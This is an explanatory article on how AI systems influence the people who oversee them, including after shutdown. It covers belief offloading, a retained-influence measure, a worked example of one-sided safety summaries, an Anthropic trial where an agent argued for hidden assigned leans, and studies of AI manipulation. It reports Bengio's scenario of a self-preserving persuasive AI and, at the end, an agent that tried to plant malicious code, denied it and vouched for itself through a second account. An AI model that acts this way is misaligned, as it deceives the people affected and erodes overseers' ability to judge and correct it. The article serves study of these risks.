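# How an AI system's influence can outlast it through the people who oversee it

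## How can an AI system that has been switched off still affect decisions?

An AI system that has been switched off can still affect decisions because people often act on conclusions long after they drew them from its answers. Suppose an analyst reads a system's summary in March and concludes that one method is better than another. If the operator shuts the system down in June, the analyst still prefers that method and applies it in September. A rule that someone drafted with the system's help, or a database that still holds its scores, can also affect decisions after the shutdown. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that AI governance has largely overlooked what happens after a system is withdrawn, because it treats withdrawal as only a technical shutdown.

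The issue is most sensitive when the person whose mind has changed is an overseer, meaning someone who evaluates, approves, corrects, deploys or shuts down an AI system, or who sets the rules for doing so. Overseers at the company that builds the system pick the tests it has to pass, decide whether a score is good enough for release, and choose what to train its successor on. Overseers at a hospital or ministry that uses the system decide which tasks to give it. Those at a regulator decide what developers have to report and who may order a halt.

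Rules for high-risk AI commonly require a human to keep meaningful control and make the final decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Guidelines tell users to check outputs for mistakes, but the products give them almost no means of doing so, and long use of automation weakens the critical judgement that checking requires. This is a position paper based on earlier research into automation, so it gives no figure for how often overseers fail. It does give a reason not to assume that an overseer's judgement is unaffected by the system.

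### From output to decision

The system produces an output, the output changes an overseer's belief, and the overseer makes a decision based on that belief. Shutting the system down stops new outputs, but it doesn't change the outputs people have already read or the beliefs they formed from them.

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) say that a person "offloads" a belief when they leave forming or maintaining it to an AI system. This requires three conditions: the person holds the belief at least partly because of the system's output, reasons from it or acts on it, and continues to do so later and in other settings. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot for a grocery store and follows its suggestion of Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and, eventually, other people take them for someone rather posh.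 The newcomer does not need the chatbot for the later visits. Because the first condition concerns only what caused the belief, a person can meet it while feeling entirely independent.

Guingrich and colleagues also expect such a belief to affect other beliefs. They draw on a psychological model in which beliefs form a network, so changing a central belief shifts those connected to it. Their work is conceptual. They define a lasting belief taken from a machine but do not establish how common such beliefs are.

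Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, puts a similar chain into mathematics. An advisor can only send messages. In each round the person follows the message with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance, ε, changes from round to round:

ε(next round) = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε)

In the equation, η measures how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ measures how fast reliance fades by itself. Removing the advisor sets η to zero. If δ is 0.1, about 35% of the reliance remains after ten rounds, and whatever system takes over the same role can presumably use it. But each round starts with the world as the last round left it, so a person whom the advice led into a worse position continues from there, however independent they have since become. Oberman finds that a memory reset does not recover the value already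 steered away. Oberman describes the equation as a deliberate caricature, and the numbers here only illustrate it.

### Retained influence

Retained influence is the difference a system's past outputs make to decisions taken after its shutdown. For a possible decision *d*:

R(*d*) = P(*d* | the outputs the system produced) − P(*d* | neutral outputs)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". In both terms, the system is off when the overseers decide. The first term is how likely they are to choose *d* after the actual history. The second is how likely they would have been to do so if the system had done the same work without favouring any option. A value of +0.2 means that the past outputs made *d* twenty percentage points more likely and the other options together twenty points less likely.

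A lean is a system's preference for one of several defensible choices, whether it came from training, someone's instruction or accident. A lean does not guarantee influence, because R is zero if the committee would have decided the same way without it.

Neutral outputs are only one possible baseline for measuring influence. Oberman measures an advisor's power against what the person would have done with no advisor, so plain useful information counts as influence. For example, a summary that reports a real fault changes the decision, and nobody wants to undo that. A neutral summary would also report the fault, so the effect of that news cancels out when neutral outputs are the baseline. But someone has to say what a neutral summary would look like, and people will sometimes disagree, since even an alphabetical list puts one option first.

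Nobody can observe both terms for a single committee, since only one of the two histories happens. Researchers get around this by assigning leans at random across many people. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) did this with professional analysts, but the analysts made their choices while working with the agent, not after its shutdown.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory runs two AI systems, A and B, which summarise safety tests for two separate committees. Both pass the same accuracy checks and do equally good work. The tests yield two numbers each week, and a committee could reasonably rely on either. The average failure rate over all test prompts is steady and reflects ordinary use. The failure rate in the worst category of prompts reveals a dangerous weak spot, but it fluctuates because it is based on fewer prompts. B's summaries give the two numbers equal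 prominence. A's summaries report every figure correctly, but they open with the average, discuss it at length, and leave the worst category to a table at the end.

After six months the laboratory shuts both systems down. Each committee then picks one of the two metrics for deciding whether to release a new model. Suppose a committee with neutral summaries picks the average half the time, and A's summaries raise this to 70%. A's retained influence is then 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 on choosing the average and −0.2 on choosing the worst category, while B's is zero.

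The new model is tested on 1,000 prompts, 100 in each of ten categories. It fails on 2 prompts in each of nine categories and on 22 in the tenth. Its average failure rate is therefore 4% (40 of 1,000), and its rate in the worst category is 22%. The committee that A advised releases the model because the average is within its 5% limit. The committee that B advised holds the model back because the worst category exceeds its 10% limit. Neither A nor B was running during the test, and an accuracy check on their old summaries would find nothing wrong.

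One such split is weak evidence, though. With these numbers, A's committee picks the average while B's picks the worst category 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5), compared with 25% for two committees with neutral summaries. Telling the two situations apart would take many pairs of committees.

### What carries the influence

A carrier is whatever holds an AI system's influence after shutdown. In the example, the main carrier is a handful of people who have come to think of the average as *the* safety number. The carrier could also be the archive of summaries, a rule that names the average as the official metric, or a later model trained on the summaries. Such a model would hold the influence in its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour.

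Withdrawal means removing an AI system's effect on later decisions, which is a separate task from switching the system off. How hard it is depends on what carries the effect.

| Carrier | Can someone list every instance? | Can someone inspect the content? | Can someone restore an earlier state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, including code, credentials and stored data | Mostly, by searching the places the system could write to | Yes, though a lean in the wording is easy to miss | Usually: restore a backup, revoke a credential |
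| Weights of a later model | Yes, if the developer keeps records of versions and training data | Only in part; the numbers do not explain themselves | Yes, by going back to an older version or retraining, at a cost |
| Written rules | Yes | The wording, yes; the reasons behind it, often not | The wording, yes; decisions already taken under it, no |
| People's beliefs | No; views travel in conversation | Only by asking, and the person may not know the cause | No; there is no earlier copy |

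An AI system that has been switched off can still affect decisions through the beliefs it left with the people who oversaw it. Guingrich and colleagues note that beliefs tend to persist even against contradictory evidence, so telling an overseer that the system biased their view may not remove the effect. None of this shows that the effect is large. It can also fade without deliberate correction, because people forget, argue with colleagues and change jobs, whereas a stored file keeps its wording.

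The records and staff habits that carry a system's influence also reinforce one another. Frimpong describes how an organisation enters a system's risk scores into its records as if they were facts, and how staff keep using its categories and thresholds as informal good practice after the system is switched off. The evidence for this is uneven. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed an experimental hiring tool that gave applicants one to five stars and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Recruiters consulted the scores, and Amazon later dropped the project. It is unknown whether the scores changed the recruiters' judgement, and Frimpong acknowledges that any claim that they did is an inference from the mechanism.

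The case of the Dutch tax administration is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019, it used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Government reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments. The record shows that the harm outlasted the system and was slow to be repaired, but it doesn't show that officials kept thinking in ways they had learned from the algorithm.

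### Persuasion, manipulation, framing and deference

An AI system's outputs can change a decision in several ways, and the everyday words for these overlap. Persuasion is the broadest term, meaning changing beliefs or choices through communication, by sound or unsound means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in much the same way. It includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. Other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind.

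Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. It need not involve a falsehood, since playing on someone's fear can also move them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises concealment, since the target often does not realise how or why their judgement is shifting. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice, and imagine a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body. They also note that even purely rational persuasion can end badly when people lack some of the facts, which means an overseer can form a mistaken belief without being manipulated.

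Framing shapes a decision through what a text mentions, how the text describes it, and which option it presents as the default. System A did this by putting the average first. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that an answer's level of detail and the confidence of its wording can also influence which side a user takes and how strongly. Some framing is unavoidable, because one number has to come first. Framing becomes manipulation only when it works by misleading readers or bypassing their judgement.

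Deference is adopting a system's choice in place of one's own judgement, knowingly or not. It probably has less lasting influence than persuasion. A committee member who was persuaded by the system's summaries has a reason, and can apply it to questions the system never dealt with. A member who merely deferred has only the system's old answer and can't get a new one once the system is off, so the influence lasts mainly where people copy that answer as a precedent. Oberman's equations cover only deference. They leave out, for example, a driver who hears a recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead, and takes a third road. Guingrich and colleagues draw a related distinction, in which a belief that persists and keeps guiding action meets their last condition but a single act of deference does not.

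### Influence that a system intends and influence that it does not

The most alarming case is a highly persuasive AI that pursues goals its developers did not want, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues discuss in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In a hierarchical company or government, such an AI would only need to influence the leaders, and it could do so with as little as a nudge to someone choosing between two actions. A failed attempt at persuasion could reveal part of its plan, but a system that expects to be shut down or replaced has less to lose by being found out. Bengio and colleagues worry that it might therefore take the risk to preserve itself and its goals.

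An AI system might try to stay in operation, but its goals could also survive its shutdown if the people who choose its successor's training have come to favour them. This scenario depends on a system that has such goals, expects to be replaced and can reliably influence people. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence.

An AI system does not have to be malevolent to retain influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that dangerous behaviour can come from badly specified objectives or unsafe institutional incentives, without a malevolent machine. Bias is the most straightforward route. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that frame an analysis in line with their prior beliefs when the task leaves them discretion. For a medical task, the researchers also tried prompts that named the exact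 effect to estimate, and then prompts that flagged which variables came after the exposure. They conclude that clear signals of this kind may reduce the framing. This bias affects choices that the user's instructions leave open, such as which of two defensible metrics to use.

Flattery affects a person's relationship with an AI system more than their view of the question at hand. In Oberman's model, the messages with a high η are those that flatter or build dependence, and training that rewards approval can favour them. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* treats "relationship-seeking", such as mirroring a user's emotions, as a capability separate from persuasion, and notes that a system can use the resulting rapport to persuade.

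An AI system can also affect decisions through habit. Oberman describes a person who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds them usually right, and stops checking them. A year later, the person follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone, though their goals never changed.

R can be the same in all these cases because the formula has no term for intent, but intent affects where to look for bias. A system with an accidental bias will tend to favor the same side whenever the same question comes up, so repeated tests have a fair chance of finding it. A system that set out to influence one committee could show bias only in its work for that committee, and only once, shortly before its replacement, so repeated tests might miss it.

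## How does an AI system's preference become an expert's decision?

An AI system's preference can become an expert's decision when a question has more than one defensible answer and the system argues for one of them before the expert has settled on a view. The most direct evidence is a trial that Herdagdelen and colleagues ran at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's own summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the common assumption they tested, that an agent writes the code and runs the numbers but the expert still decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. The researchers gave an agent randomly chosen preferences and counted how often the experts' decisions matched them.

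### The task

The researchers recruited 50 professional analysts who could pass a test in causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, on a job for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the assignment. About 40% of Greenfields' members had joined a voluntary advisory service. The board wanted to decide whether to subsidise the service and extend it to everyone or to close it, based on whether it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but did not say how to measure productivity.

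The analysts had to make four choices to reach an estimate. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) sets out the two options for each choice, and 新智元 reports how many analysts ended up with the option their agent favoured.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
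| How to weight the farms | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count more | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only | The full membership | 81% |

A competent analyst could choose either comparison method, because each relies on an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the enrolled farms' productivity after they joined and subtracts the change in the other farms' productivity over the same period. It works if both groups would have followed the same trend had the enrolled farms not joined. Levels adjustment compares the productivity of the two groups directly and corrects for known differences between them, such as size. It works if the records capture every difference that matters.

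Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change the answer. Suppose, for example, that the advice raises yield per hectare by 5% but also raises costs per hectare by 3%. Yield per dollar then rises by only about 2% (1.05 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.02). Without making a mistake, one analyst could measure yield per hectare and tell the board that the service passes its test, while another could measure yield per dollar and report that it fails.

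For every analyst and every choice, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. A fifth coin flip set its lean on the final recommendation. The agent's instructions, in a system prompt that the analyst could not see, were to treat the assigned lean as its own considered view, bring it up when the analysis reached that point, and defend it with the strongest case the data allowed. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

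### What the analysts chose

The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. Since a coin picked the lean, they would have matched it about half the time if the agent had had no effect at all. The 86% therefore includes some luck: an analyst who was always going to use yield per hectare counts as agreeing whenever the coin happens to land that way. Suppose the lean settles a share *f* of the choices and the rest match it half the time. Then

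f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.86

and *f* is 0.72. Herdagdelen and colleagues get the same number by a different route. They take how often analysts chose an option when the agent leaned towards it, and subtract how often they chose it when the agent leaned away. They call the result the flip rate, and it was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. Roughly seven in ten of these choices would have gone the other way if the coin had.

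The flip rate compares one lean with the opposite lean, whereas the formula for retained influence compares a lean with neutral outputs. If the two leans have equally strong effects, each moves choices about 36 points from neutral while the agent is still running.

In 38 cases an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. The analyst then switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. The researchers put the difference at 53 points, compared with 72 points across all choices, so stating a preference first may offer some protection. But 38 cases are few, and analysts who state a view early may simply be harder to persuade. One analyst, whose session Tamkin described publicly, spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. Claude Code wrote the program and then argued against two of the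 plan's choices, as the coin flips required, and the analyst gave way in a single line.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closing it. The researchers estimate the effect at 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, which misses the usual 5% threshold because a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect. They also tested whether the lean could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. The estimated effect was 23 points, but with a p-value of 0.110 it could easily be chance.

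The effect was probably weaker because the analysts had little left to decide. Once an analyst had an estimate of, say, 5%, the board's threshold largely determined the recommendation, and the agent had already influenced the estimate. An extra analysis supports this explanation. The four earlier leans, with no other information about the analyst, correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, and it covers at most 50 recommendations, so the 82% is much less secure than the 86%. If the result holds, a rule that reserves only the final decision for a human protects the step that matters least.

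### How far the result carries

The effect on the four analytical choices is far too large to be due to chance. It is less clear how well it carries over to other work. KIberblick's German trade-press report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan stops researchers from picking their tests after seeing the results, so the late date is a real weakness. Still, it is hard to see how a convenient choice of test could produce a gap of 72 points.

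The setting matters more. The client was fictional and the data were synthetic, so a bad recommendation would have hurt nobody, and the analysts had only about an hour to think. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience. Someone who had spent ten years measuring farm productivity might have arrived with a firm opinion about how to do it. The researchers also did not follow up with the analysts, so the trial cannot show whether anyone still preferred yield per dollar a month later.

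Another limit is that the agent was instructed to take a side, which ordinary products are not. Ordinary products still have leans of their own. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. That figure does not measure how hard an ordinary agent would argue for those options, so the effect of an ordinary lean could be much smaller than 72 points.

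IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, says that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how much analysts followed the AI's lean. With only 50 people, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans, but it makes it unlikely that seniority alone gives near-immunity.

### What the analysts said afterwards

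After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire that asked why they had made each choice instead of the alternative. They could not look back at their conversation with the agent. In the questionnaire, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

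The analysts recalled most of their choices correctly, but their answers left out where the reasons came from. The 15% figure does not prove that everyone else was unaware of the agent's part, because people explaining a method normally give the reason for it, whoever first came up with it. Still, anyone who relied on these answers to judge how much the agent had contributed would badly underestimate it.

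Nobody suspected that the agent had an assigned position, and the analysts' confidence did not indicate who had followed its lean either. The researchers asked them to rate their confidence in their conclusion from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation on it). Those who had followed the lean on all four choices averaged 71, and those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73.

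According to 新智元, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called this classic subliminal manipulation, which is only partly right because the agent made its arguments openly and the analysts could weigh them. But the system prompt had the agent present the result of a coin flip as a considered view, which misled the analysts about how much its preference was worth. An agent whose preference came from training would not need this deception, so the same pattern of choices could arise without manipulation.

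### How agreement comes about

An honest argument can produce agreement because it can be sound and still leave out half of the case. Suppose an analyst has no opinion on whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar. The agent gives three good reasons for yield per dollar, and the analyst confirms that all three are true. Nobody gives the three equally good reasons for yield per hectare, so the analyst chooses yield per dollar. Checking the agent's claims more carefully would not have helped, because they were true. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and analysts often did not ask.

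Order also matters, because whoever speaks first sets the starting point. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, an effect that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Once someone has proposed a number or a plan, people tend to adjust it rather than start again. Herdagdelen and colleagues suspect that many of the analysts had not yet formed an opinion, so they had nothing to weigh against the agent's suggestion. However, the trial did not randomise who spoke first, and the agent gave arguments along with its early suggestions, so the trial cannot separate the effect of being first from the effect of being persuasive.

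A default can settle a choice without persuading anyone. An agent that writes an analysis has to choose a method. If it writes a difference-in-differences program and the program runs, the analyst already has a result. To get levels adjustment instead, the analyst has to notice that there was a choice and interrupt work that is going well. Otherwise, the agent's option stands. In 39% of the decisions in the trial, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Some of those analysts may have silently considered both options and agreed with the agent, which would look the same as accepting the default.

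People are less likely to reopen a choice when accepting it saves effort. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports a study in which 20 professionals with varying data-science experience thought aloud while using the same AI agent on an assessment that a large US company uses to hire data scientists. Participants who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they completed less. Checking always takes immediate effort, but it helps only if there is a problem to find.

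This may also explain why expertise seemed to help in Iqbal's study but not reliably in the Anthropic trial. Experts can see that an invalid solution is invalid when they examine it, but when they examine a choice between two defensible options, they find the chosen one defensible and have no reason to keep looking. Both studies are small and measured different things, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

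### When one option is plainly worse

Researchers have also tested advisers that promote options with little or no merit. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people rate their options in everyday decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the experiment in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises that version. Some decisions were financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be worse. The worse options included a product that did not exist, a subscription that was hard to leave, and blaming oneself.

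One group of participants got a neutral adviser. A second got an adviser with a hidden instruction to promote one of the worse options, and a third got an adviser with the same kind of instruction plus a set of established influence tactics. The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that a person would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight. (If 20% of people preferred it initially, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise that to about 56%.) Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones.

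Most participants still found the misaligned advisers helpful. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% found one of them helpful, almost the same as the 87.2% for the neutral adviser. The gap was wider in the financial decisions, where 86.8% and 78.9% found the misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Some people evidently noticed a problem, but all three advisers would have passed a satisfaction survey.

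Telling people about an adviser's interest may not protect them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose that fund by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as effective when the researchers presented it as a bank's product and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

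The gap between Greubel and colleagues' two chatbots was about 50 points, compared with a flip rate of 72 in the Anthropic trial. The comparison is rough at best because the participants and tasks were so different, but it fits the idea that people are harder to sway when a question has a right answer. Someone who compares two funds may find that one is worse, but no amount of comparing will show that yield per dollar is the wrong measure.

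Randazzo and colleagues studied consultants who did try to check a language model's answers. Checking led to more persuasion from the model, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". Suppose a consultant has sound doubts about a conclusion and asks the model that produced it for a justification. If the model responds with more arguments for the same conclusion, the consultant has heard even more of one side. In the Anthropic trial, the trouble was often that analysts did not question the agent, but Randazzo and colleagues' finding suggests that questioning it does not always solve the problem.

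### When agreement is reasonable

An analyst can follow an AI agent without being careless. Research on overreliance mostly uses questions with a known answer, where people rely too much if they accept wrong advice and too little if they reject correct advice. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that these definitions do not work when both options are defensible. In their trial no choice was wrong, so nobody could have relied on the agent too much in that sense.

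Following the agent every time can even be the best strategy. Suppose an analyst has no view of their own and believes that the agent picks the more suitable option 60% of the time. If that belief is right, an analyst who always follows the agent gets the more suitable option 60% of the time. One who follows it in only 60% of cases and does the opposite in the rest gets it 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So an undecided analyst who thinks the agent is even slightly better than chance does best by always agreeing with it, and an agreement rate of 86% is not in itself a sign of poor judgement. In the trial, the agent's preference was no more informative than a coin flip, but the analysts had no way of knowing that.

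It is harder to say the same of the analysts who had already taken a side. If they trusted their own judgement more than the agent's, its disagreement alone should not have moved them. They may have heard an argument that was new to them, which is a good reason to change one's mind, or decided the point was not worth a dispute. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The agent's influence would be more likely to outlast it if they were persuaded.

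The agent was also good at the rest of the job. Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. Reviewers who did not know which analysts had used the agent found serious errors of method or coding in 6 of those 11 analyses (55%), compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits, and a group that small gives only a rough error rate. Still, a gap this wide suggests that an employer that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence could get more analyses with serious errors.

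The analysts' choices would have had some bias even without the agent. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on a project in which many teams of social scientists analysed the same data on immigration and support for social policy. It cites a reanalysis in which the researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their results differed. Those beliefs influenced choices such as which survey years to include. When the experimenters gave two AI coding agents an anti-immigration belief in the prompt, each agent's average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

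This result also limits what we can learn from the Anthropic trial about how an agent comes to favour an option. Telling an agent to hold a general opinion did not detectably bias its analysis, but telling it to favour and argue for a specific option shifted the analysts' choices a great deal. Anyone worried about an agent's influence should therefore look at which options it tends to recommend, since these may have little to do with any opinions it expresses.

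When an agent takes over these choices, its preferences replace the analyst's. When people with different beliefs analyse the same data, their results differ, so readers can see that the answer depends on judgement. If they all use agents with the same preferences, their results may agree, hiding this dependence from readers.

### Proposed remedies

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's opinion before giving their own. They also want tools to make decision points visible during the work, and they encourage analysts to state their assumptions. They think organisations should decide which choices need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them, because a signature on a report is now weaker evidence that the person who signed it thought independently.

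The trial tested none of these remedies, since all 50 analysts who used the agent had one that argued for a single side. Presenting both cases seems the most promising, because it addresses the one-sidedness that the researchers blame. However, it leaves the default in place, because the agent still has to write the program one way or the other. Asking for the user's opinion first looks weaker, because the analysts who had stated an opinion before the agent did still switched 60% of the time when it disagreed. It might work better if people also had to write down their reasons, which the trial did not require.

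Users can do some of this themselves. KIberblick advises them to note which way they lean before writing the prompt, to ask for the best argument on the other side, and to record which alternatives the agent suggested and which they examined on their own. Turner proposes standing instructions, in a file the agent reads when it starts work, to make each choice explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner also wants to know how the conclusions would change under the alternatives before signing an analysis.

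Finding that out takes little work when an agent writes the code. Four choices with two options each make sixteen analyses, and the agent could run them all. If the service passes the board's test in fifteen of them, the agent's preferences hardly matter. If it passes in eight, the board learns that the data do not settle the question and that it must define productivity. With this approach, the analyst doesn't have to resist a good argument, which people seem to find difficult. But it covers only the options that someone has thought to list, and an agent that draws up the list can leave out one the analyst would have wanted.

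## Have AI systems changed the minds of people who oversee them?

AI systems have changed the minds of some people who oversee them, but the public record contains no clear case of a system talking an overseer out of a safety decision. A Google engineer whose job included testing a chatbot came to believe it was sentient. Anthropic changed part of how it retires models after a model made requests in an interview. The analysts who adopted the leans assigned to Claude Code had no authority over it, and most other measurements come from people even further from oversight, such as ordinary users and paid volunteers. The effects in those groups range from almost nothing to very large, depending mostly on whether the conversation is about the subject at issue.

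### The engineer who tested LaMDA

In the autumn of 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing whether LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation, produced discriminatory or hateful speech. He also talked with it about religion and personhood, and became convinced that it was sentient. The Washington Post reported in June 2022 that he had taken his evidence to senior managers, who looked into the claim and rejected it. He had also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and fired him in July.

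Lemoine was one of LaMDA's overseers because he evaluated it, and his new belief affected how he thought Google should oversee it. He argued publicly that engineers should ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. According to the Post, a conversation with LaMDA also changed his mind about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, the fictional rule that a robot must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with protecting or obeying people.

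Lemoine's statements and actions are on record, but we can only infer how far LaMDA caused his belief. He said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist, so his religious convictions probably mattered too. He also asked leading questions. In the conversation he published, he told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. A model trained to continue a conversation plausibly will tend to answer yes to such a question, so LaMDA could have influenced his belief without any plan to do so.

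Lemoine kept defending his belief that LaMDA was sentient in interviews after he lost his job and his access to the system. But his belief doesn't seem to have changed what Google did with LaMDA. The people with the authority to decide reviewed the same evidence and disagreed with him.

### Anthropic's interviews with models before retirement

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interviewing each model before retiring it. Interviewers ask about the model's development and use, and record any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences.

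Anthropic had tried interviewing Claude Sonnet 3.6 about its retirement. The model's answers were mostly neutral, but they included requests to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had grown attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a support page for users moving from one model to another. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept the model available to paying users. It also gave Opus 3 a blog, because the model had expressed an interest in continuing to share its writing.

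This influence is open and sanctioned, and it outlasts the model because the protocol also applies to later models. It is less clear how much of it is due to the model. Anthropic presents the protocol and the support page as responses to Sonnet 3.6's requests, but a company that pilots an interview would probably standardise it anyway, and users had already complained loudly about losing GPT-4o. To judge the model's effect, we would need to know what Anthropic would have done if the model had expressed no preference in its interview, and nobody knows that. The requests may also reflect Anthropic's own priorities, since Anthropic trained the model to care about users.

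Model behaviour also affected the policy by providing evidence. Anthropic made the commitments partly because Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. Overseers should want to be influenced by this kind of evidence. Anthropic has also asked Claude models to comment on the written constitution that guides their training. A model with unwanted goals could use any of these channels, but the interview at least produces a transcript, and staff can consider each request knowing where it came from.

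### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI reversed its decision to retire GPT-4o, an older model, because of pressure from customers. The company removed GPT-4o from the menu in ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some because they had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying users. OpenAI finally retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

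GPT-4o affected its users, who put pressure on OpenAI, but there is no sign that it persuaded anyone at the company. Its appeal came partly from its training. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o for user engagement, which made it flattering. This tendency to please people probably helped delay its shutdown by six months, though nobody intended it as a defence against shutdown. It may also have affected later models, because OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

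It is unclear how much of the protest came from emotional attachment. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others objected to losing it without notice, as they might with any software. This kind of influence also has limits, since OpenAI gave in when the protest was loud but later retired the model once few people still used it.

### The maintainer who refused

In the summer of 2026, a model deliberately tried to persuade someone who had to approve its work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how an agent running Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, wrongly concluded that a real software project was connected to the exercise.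 The agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into the project. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The project's maintainer, who decides which contributions to accept, closed the agent's request without accepting the code.

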